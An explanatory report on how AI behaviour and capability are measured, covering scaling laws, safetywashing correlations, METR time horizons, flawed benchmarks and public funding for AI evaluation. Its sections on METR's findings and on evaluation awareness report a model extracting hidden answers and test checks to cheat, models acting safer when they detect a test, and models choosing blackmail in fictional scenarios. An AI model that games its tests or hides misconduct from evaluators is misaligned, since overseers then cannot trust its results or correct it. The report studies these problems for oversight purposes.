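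The rule is still used, with amendments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result from a partly reconstructed dataset, disputed the confidence intervals Hoffmann's team reported. Developers now often train models on more text than the rule recommends, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. They also use computation for reinforcement learning and for letting a model work longer on each answer, which neither formula covers.

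Developers clearly used the laws to divide their budgets. It is harder to establish how much the laws enlarged those budgets, because companies could also see without them that each bigger model worked better than the last.

### Tests that become targets

An earlier case was in computer vision, where academic researchers released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories the main object in a photograph belonged to. The winner in 2011 failed on about 26% of the photographs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet failed on about 15%, while the next-best team still failed on 26%. Most competitors soon switched to neural networks, and by 2015 the best error rate was below 4%.

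Neural networks were already decades old by then. The contest contributed both a common measure, which made a large improvement hard to dismiss, and the photographs from which the networks learned.

Developers can now use a test even more directly, by training a system on its scores. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Any test with an automatic scorer can be used this way. SWE-bench, for instance, was built to measure how well AI can program. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source program and then runs the program's own checks on the repair. In 2024, researchers released SWE-Gym, a set of more than 2,000 training tasks modelled on SWE-bench's. Agents trained on it scored higher on SWE-bench because they had become better at repairing software.

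Training against a safety test could help if it removes the fault, which depends on what earns a high score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of AI agents at work show unsafe behaviour. About 53% of the records do. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they compared, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who trained for that score might end up with a monitor that flags everything as unsafe.

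### Induction heads and a new architecture

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Many of its supporters hope it will reveal faults that behavioural tests miss. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms that search a text for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The researchers suggested that such mechanisms explain most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

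Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve state space models, a rival to the Transformer design behind most language models. Attention in a Transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the text takes about four times as much of that computation. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text, but they were worse at language.

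To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two exercises based on the induction-head research. In one, a model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. In the other, it had to recall which value belonged to which key. On the first exercise, attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, and guessing would score about 5%. The team concluded that the state space models couldn't remember what came after a particular event or compare distant tokens. They built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% on the first exercise and 99.8% on the second.

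H3 also predicted real text better than the older designs did. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In models of about 125 million parameters, perplexity was 24.0 for the better of the older designs, 21.0 for H3 and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6, but an older state space design with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer didn't depend on H3. The team's much faster training method came from engineering for particular chips and didn't draw on the work on induction heads.

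The paper started an argument among AI safety researchers about whether to publish interpretability work. Some argued that capability work is easier than safety work and has more people doing it, so a general discovery will help capability first. They wanted researchers to study narrower questions, such as how models represent values, and to publish only findings relevant to those questions. Others replied that researchers had used toy exercises long before anyone described induction heads, that almost no design inspired by interpretability had lasted in the largest models, and that barriers to publication would damage a young field.

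The claim that these designs don't last is weaker than it was in 2023. Work on Mamba, a later state space model, also used an induction exercise, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability probably deserves a small share of the credit, because Mamba's designers could have thought of testing recall without it.

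### When a safety test measures capability

A funder who avoids all of this and pays only for safety tests may still reward capability by accident. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often that could happen. They combined models' results on a dozen capability tests into one score, using the weighting that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the main analysis. They correlated it with the same models' results on safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the capability score and the safety test rank the models identically, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

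| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people are likely to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
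| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four tests in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Around half of the safety tests in the study correlated highly with capability. A company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A prize for the best TruthfulQA score would largely have rewarded model size.

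Larger models did better on tests of moral knowledge but worse on tests of moral conduct, where they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because it is hard to predict how a test will correlate with capability.

Some of the team presented the work in a 2024 post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues), where a commenter objected that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the tests. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. adamk accepted that the correlations don't show causes and said researchers should recalculate them as training methods change. The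 post applies its criticism to tests that people try to improve on, not to tests that only check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Later research partly confirms the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate. Ren's team had judged bias tests mostly free of the problem, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, is more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

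Recent tests of AI agents suggest that conduct depends a good deal on the developer. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives models reasons and opportunities to misbehave at work, average misalignment among ten leading models ranged from near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents keep to the task a user gave them, and GPT-5.5, the most capable model tested, did comparatively badly. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct across 21 models), but they call the analysis exploratory. If capable models differ this much, developers have room to improve their models' conduct without making them more capable, and a test can help them do it.

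### Would developers have found these things anyway?

Scaling laws would almost certainly have been worked out anyway. Joel Hestness and colleagues published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017 (cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025), and OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the later research themselves because they stood to gain from it. AlexNet's success also depended less on ImageNet than it seems, since neural networks were already winning smaller image contests in 2011.

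But a discovery that would have been made anyway might have been made later. Hoffmann's team corrected Kaplan's recipe after two years, and in the meantime several companies trained models that were too large for their budgets. Publishing the correction in 2020 would have sped up the whole field. So on this reply, a funder isn't to blame for such knowledge existing, but can still be to blame for how early it arrives. The reply is also a reason for the funder to stay out, because public money adds little where companies are already paying.

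### Is measuring danger different from measuring returns?

Paying for a sycophancy score seems less likely to encourage a larger investment than paying for a scaling law, because only the scaling law helps a developer predict what another million dollars will buy. This difference is clearest for tests of propensities. A test of dangerous capability is often a capability test with the score reversed, as the −0.88 for WMDP suggests, and a developer or a foreign government could use it to track progress towards a weapon.

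Even a propensity test can help a developer sell more. Customers want agents that follow their instructions, so a company that stops its agent from straying off task makes it both safer and more attractive to buyers. The extra sales may help fund the next model. This would speed development much less than a scaling law does, and the improvement in safety would be real.

The research on induction heads is hard to classify, because the Anthropic researchers were trying to understand how existing models work and measured neither danger nor returns. Within a year, other people used the work in a new architecture.

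### Sharing some results and keeping others

Researchers who want to publish what helps safety and withhold what helps capability have to predict how others will use their findings. To keep induction heads from Fu's team, Anthropic would have had to foresee that a description of existing models could help someone design a different kind. A rule strict enough to block that paper would also have blocked a lot of harmless work.

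Secrecy about scaling laws would have slowed OpenAI's rivals for a while, but not OpenAI. It would also have made the mistake in Kaplan's scaling laws harder to find. Hoffmann's team could correct it because Kaplan's team had published its methods, whereas Bothe apparently never saw the report that explained his graphite measurement.

Selective sharing works better for tests. An evaluator can publish a model's score and the general method while keeping the questions private, so that nobody can train on them. But fewer people can then find faults in the test. For example, R-Judge's records and scoring code were public, which let Wang and colleagues work out what a model that flags every record as unsafe would score. Evaluators could let a few independent teams inspect a private test, although developers would then have to trust those teams.

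A funder can also screen projects before they produce results it might want to withhold, by asking whether a company that cared only about capability would pay for the research. Such a company would pay for work on scaling laws and programming tests, so a funder that wants to slow the race can decline to fund these. It would pay much less to learn whether its model flatters users or commits blackmail in a simulated office. Nobody can say with much confidence whether it would pay for a general study of how models work.

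## How well AI behaviour can be measured now

A funder might decline to support research on scaling laws and pay only for tests of what AI systems might do wrong. For such a test to delay a release, someone at the company has to defend the result to colleagues who would rather sell the product. In 2026, evaluators warned that some of their own best-known results were unreliable, largely because AI systems were improving faster than anyone could build tests for them.

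### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI agents is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed it because it was unclear what scores on existing tests implied about real work.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates the time. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

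$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that educational testers use. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model's 50% time horizon *h* is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6. The model then has a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold does not measure reliability, which is what most users care about.

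The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The model in the example would complete even a 30-hour task 37% of the time, so the suite has no tasks that it nearly always fails.

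Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

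In March, METR (2026) published a check of how much its own choices affected its results. About 15% of the tasks were public. Without them, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few of them happened to suit the model.

In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, but its estimated time horizon fell to 9 hours. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

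### Three values for one model

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden checks on its work.

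| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

If horizons double every four months, the gap between the first and last values equals about 18 months of progress. The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This probably understates Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates Sol's ability, and excluding those attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

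METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The time horizon, which was meant to inform this judgement, therefore contributed very little to it.

The cheating was informative even without a curve to interpret it. A developer could reasonably hold back an agent that steals the answers to its tasks, whatever its time horizon. But METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

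### METR's November updates

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

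*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports secondhand that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. The longer tasks became available six months after METR warned about time-horizon values above 16 hours, and Astra was released during those six months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found the trend much more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling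 time, because if every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long too.

Measurement error makes time horizons better for planning than for triggering a pause. Suppose two companies agree to stop when a model reaches a time horizon of 100 hours, and an evaluator measures 60. The true value could be anywhere from 26 to 138 hours. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups stopped cooperating when they knew a threshold only to within 7%. The companies could avoid part of the problem by defining the limit as a success rate on a named set of tasks, much as the American proposal of 1960 limited nuclear tests by seismic magnitude instead of kilotons. They would then agree on whether a model had crossed the limit, but they still wouldn't know how dangerous a model at that limit was.

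METR has also tried to measure the speed of development from inside a company, working at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic argued that the evidence could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if one wants a slower race, but it means outsiders mostly have to trust METR's estimate without being able to check it.

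### Tests that run out or contain mistakes

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after launch. The two scores aren't quite comparable because Epoch had revised the set in June, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

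OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that people had already screened for quality. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The auditors chose problems where they expected trouble, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of it.

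Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If a model fails 350 of the 500 problems, the 82 faulty ones can account for less than a quarter of its failures, but if it fails only 100, they could account for most of them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A difference in score between two strong models may therefore reflect how much each one remembers from training.

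### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the property in its name. Suppose a test of reasoning accepts only answers in an unusual format. A model that reasons well but formats badly will fail, and its developer can raise the score without improving its reasoning. The truthfulness test in Ren's study had the same kind of fault, because its scores mostly tracked capability.

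In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Many tested abstract properties, such as reasoning or safety, whose definitions are vague or disputed. Only 16% of the papers describing the tests used statistical methods to compare models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a two-point difference between models is more than luck.

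METR measures time horizons on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, not on work in general. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that agents in these tasks don't deal with other agents and rarely have to economise on a scarce resource. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from other work in these ways, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

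Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between how AI performs on test suites and on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's test suite, by contrast, OpenAI's best model has a 50% success rate on tasks of about a week.

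Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the benchmark trend predicts agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they manage inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those they manage inside Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because he extrapolated a time horizon from another index and adjusted OpenAI's figures himself. Part of the gap also arises because METR times newcomers to a task, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert in that field.

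Which number is more relevant to a decision about danger depends on the kind of work involved. Breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks more than OpenAI's, because the attacker has a clear goal and finds out at once whether an attempt worked. An agent that runs a hospital's computers does messier work, more like OpenAI's tasks.

Evaluators acknowledge this problem in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford says evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from a single model to several agents working together, and calls the situation "a mess". But Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, considers the results some of the best available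 evidence about models' safety.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes training two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

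Test results can be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If further training raises recognition to 96%, they will measure 0.4%, even though the model still misbehaves just as often with customers.

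The problem has since grown. METR found substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat, they aren't pursuing a goal beyond the task in front of them.

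METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol's misconduct and that OpenAI had reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR added that ordinary tests before release can't settle whether such a model has improved or learned to hide its misconduct, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

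A bad test result is better evidence than a good one, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. When a model conceals its mistakes, its developer learns something definite, even if sceptics can argue about how realistic the test was. Current tests can therefore support a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead, and a company misuses them if it releases every model in which its evaluators find no fault.

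### How early to start paying

A new test has to suit the models that exist when it is finished. If time horizons double every four months and a test suite takes 18 months to build, models will by then handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{18/4} = 2^{4.5} \approx 23$$

The factor depends heavily on how fast models improve and how long the suite takes:

| Time to build the suite | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
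|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |

If the faster trend holds, a funder who pays now for tasks at the limit of today's models will get a suite that is already saturated when it is delivered. If today's models have a 12-hour time horizon, designers should write tasks that take about 270 hours, plus some longer ones that the models tested will fail.

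Such tasks are expensive to calibrate. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in another project, one person's attempt at a 12-hour task costs $1,800. An attempt at a 270-hour task costs about $41,000 and takes nearly seven working weeks. With more money, many people can work at once, but each attempt still takes as long. Designers can save time by releasing the first tasks while they build the rest.

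If a suite takes 18 months to build and lasts only 14, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, a single grant would leave a gap before the next suite is ready. To avoid that gap, the funder has to start on the replacement four months before releasing the original.

A test that takes a long time to produce can still be useful. In February 2025, the company Scale AI announced a partnership with the American government's AI testing centre. Their first test, 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared 20 months later, in October 2026. The best models answered only about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so the test could still measure improvement. It also showed that models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, which a capability score alone would have missed. Scale keeps the questions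 private.

Even a finished test takes time to run. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 working days are often necessary. Early funding achieves little if evaluators get the model only days before its release.

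### Scores or inquiry

This decay has led some critics to argue that governments rely too much on scores. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco start from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They compare AI testing with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. They think better tests can reduce the problem but can't remove it.

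Under a proposal called "oversight as inquiry", overseers would keep checking whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure. They would use several measures instead of one combined score and compare gains on tests with results in real use. If scores suddenly reached the top of a test's scale, they would treat this as a finding about how developers respond to tests. Every major test would expire unless somebody revalidated it.

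A model's parameters stay fixed during an ordinary evaluation, so it adapts only after somebody trains it on the test or on something similar. Gasser and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they claim that models learn from a test while taking it, with no human involved. The need for training also means that a private test should stay useful longer than a public one. But Sol searched for hidden answers during the test itself, so keeping the questions private isn't a complete defence.

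Inquiry is also a weaker restraint on companies in a race than a score limit. A company can promise in advance to delay a release if a score passes a limit, and outsiders can see whether it kept the promise. Holding a company to the outcome of an open-ended discussion is much harder, especially if the people who want to release can prolong the discussion until launch day.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, is more hopeful about measurement. Taylor helped set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. He points to chip manufacturers, who measure a silicon wafer after each production step because a test at the end shows only that the wafer failed. An AI developer could similarly test for deception at each stage of training. If deception appeared between two stages, engineers would know which change to examine and could correct it before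 the company announced a launch date. Taylor wants public money to pay for evaluators who would do this testing inside AI laboratories.

Taylor also wants the government to publish its tests, as it does the encryption methods that protect its own systems. The comparison only partly works, because a public encryption method is safe as long as each user keeps a secret key, whereas a developer can train a model on a public test. A closer equivalent is to publish the method and keep the questions secret, as Scale does. Taylor's best examples are mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but a computer can't check an agent's honesty in the same way.

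His optimism still has some support from history, since seismologists replaced their unreliable first-motion method with a much better one in about a decade. But AI behaviour may be harder to measure because, unlike a bomb's signal, it may change in response to the methods used to detect it.

Some researchers are already trying measures that should stay useful for longer. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The task is to keep improving something, so there is no last question for a model to reach. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the horizons of six AI models ranged from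 $0 to $3,300. The human figure is rough because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

Gasser's proposal to let tests expire does not settle what a developer should do when a test expires before its replacement is ready, which matters a great deal in a race. If the developer may go ahead, everyone who wants an early release gains from delays in building the new test. If the developer has to wait, it has a strong reason to help evaluators finish the test, and perhaps also to press them to make it easy.

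## What has been spent on measuring AI, and what specialists would fund

If a test of AI behaviour lasts little more than a year, evaluators need money every year to replace it. The British and American governments now provide some of that money. The amounts are easy to overstate because politicians often announce them together with money for other things.

### British budgets

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before companies release them. DSIT (2025), the science ministry that runs it, planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its current operations. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, and gives its funding as both £240 million and about £66 million a year. The £240 million is the sum of the four annual budgets of £60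 million, not additional funding.

In October 2026, the government promised the Institute another £120 million. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), this will pay for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money will cover. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

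*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the package for "AI security" at more than £415 million, but less than a third goes to the Institute. The rest is for biological security, cyber defence and finding weaknesses in important computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That unit may learn a good deal about how agents behave, but only after an incident has happened.

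The Institute, too, spends only part of its money on measurement. It also advises policymakers and looks for ways to make AI safer, partly through more than £15 million in grants. One £5 million fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, offers up to £200,000 per project for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. DSIT gives a single figure for the whole Institute, so outsiders can't tell how much is spent on tests.

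The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, leads a separate Centre for AI Measurement with £10.5 million of government money. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre's main task is to help companies develop tools for checking that AI systems are safe and effective, and bring those tools to market sooner. The AI minister expects this to speed up AI adoption. Much of the work will therefore be closer to product testing than to precursor research.

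### American budgets

The US Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $1.85 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instruction to spend at least $55 million of it on AI research and measurement science. Up to $10 million of that could go to the government's AI testing centre, which opened as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

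The centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about half of what American seismology received in an average year under Project Vela before 1970, without adjusting for inflation. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* that the United States had announced less money for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore.

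Some of the American money is for measuring rivals' AI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that lawmakers directed NIST to evaluate both American and Chinese AI capabilities. As in the race models, the results could make either side more or less careful, depending on how close the race turns out to be.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. At a hearing in July 2026, he said the centre would probably need closer to $100 million. He had proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody knew exactly how much the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science official, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more money.

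The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for the centre in fiscal 2027 and a cut of about 30% to NIST as a whole. The White House had asked for a larger cut to NIST, of $993 million (FedScoop, *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*). Neither plan was law by mid-November. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, reported that government funding would expire on 11 December and that Congress might pass only a stopgap. This uncertainty makes it hard to plan a test that takes 18 months to build.

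Most people who want a bigger budget don't want to slow the race. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations asked Congress in April to raise NIST's funding for AI. They argued that better testing would help maintain the American lead and build the public trust that innovation needs.

### The comparison with data centres

The British sums can be converted to dollars for a rough annual total using the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

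| Budget | Original sum | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | £60 million | $81 million |
| Centre for AI Measurement, full award | £10.5 million | $14 million |
| NIST research on AI, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | $55 million |
| Total | | About $150 million |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The four companies would therefore spend about $4,800 for every dollar in the table. If the British government spent the whole extra £120 million in one year, they would still spend about $2,300 for every dollar.

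This comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. The $725 billion pays for buildings and chips that will last for years and also serve ordinary cloud customers, while evaluators mainly need staff and can rent computers. The $150 million also leaves out spending by foundations, the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, and the other governments in the international network of AI institutes. It also excludes the testing that AI companies fund themselves, which may well be the largest of these.

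In other ways the gap is larger than it looks. Much of the $150 million pays for standards, advice and repairs, and the £10.5 million probably has to last more than a year. The $725 billion excludes researchers' salaries and everything that Chinese companies spend.

Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an even larger ratio from the Center for a New American Security, $23,000 of private investment in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource. That programme gives researchers computing power, data and training. It has supported more than 600 research and education projects, but only some of them measure how AI behaves.

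These ratios don't show how much measurement would be enough, since a cheap result can be influential, as Fermi's graphite measurement was. A funder learns more by working out what a useful test would cost.

### What the money can buy

A few million dollars may not buy evaluators enough human working time. One person's attempt at a 270-hour task costs about $41,000 at the rate METR once assumed, so the American centre's $10 million would pay for about 250 attempts, or roughly one for each task in a suite the size of METR's, with nothing left for staff or computers. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks will have to be eight times as long a year later, and $10 million will pay for only about 30 attempts. On these assumptions, an evaluator with a flat budget has to find a cheaper method or measure less.

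Money helps governments recruit testing experts, but they can't easily match what AI companies pay. Kratsios told the hearing that these experts could earn more in the private sector, and he wanted the centre to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Short stays make it easier to recruit people who know how the latest models work, but an evaluator who expects to return to an AI company has some reason to avoid upsetting future employers.

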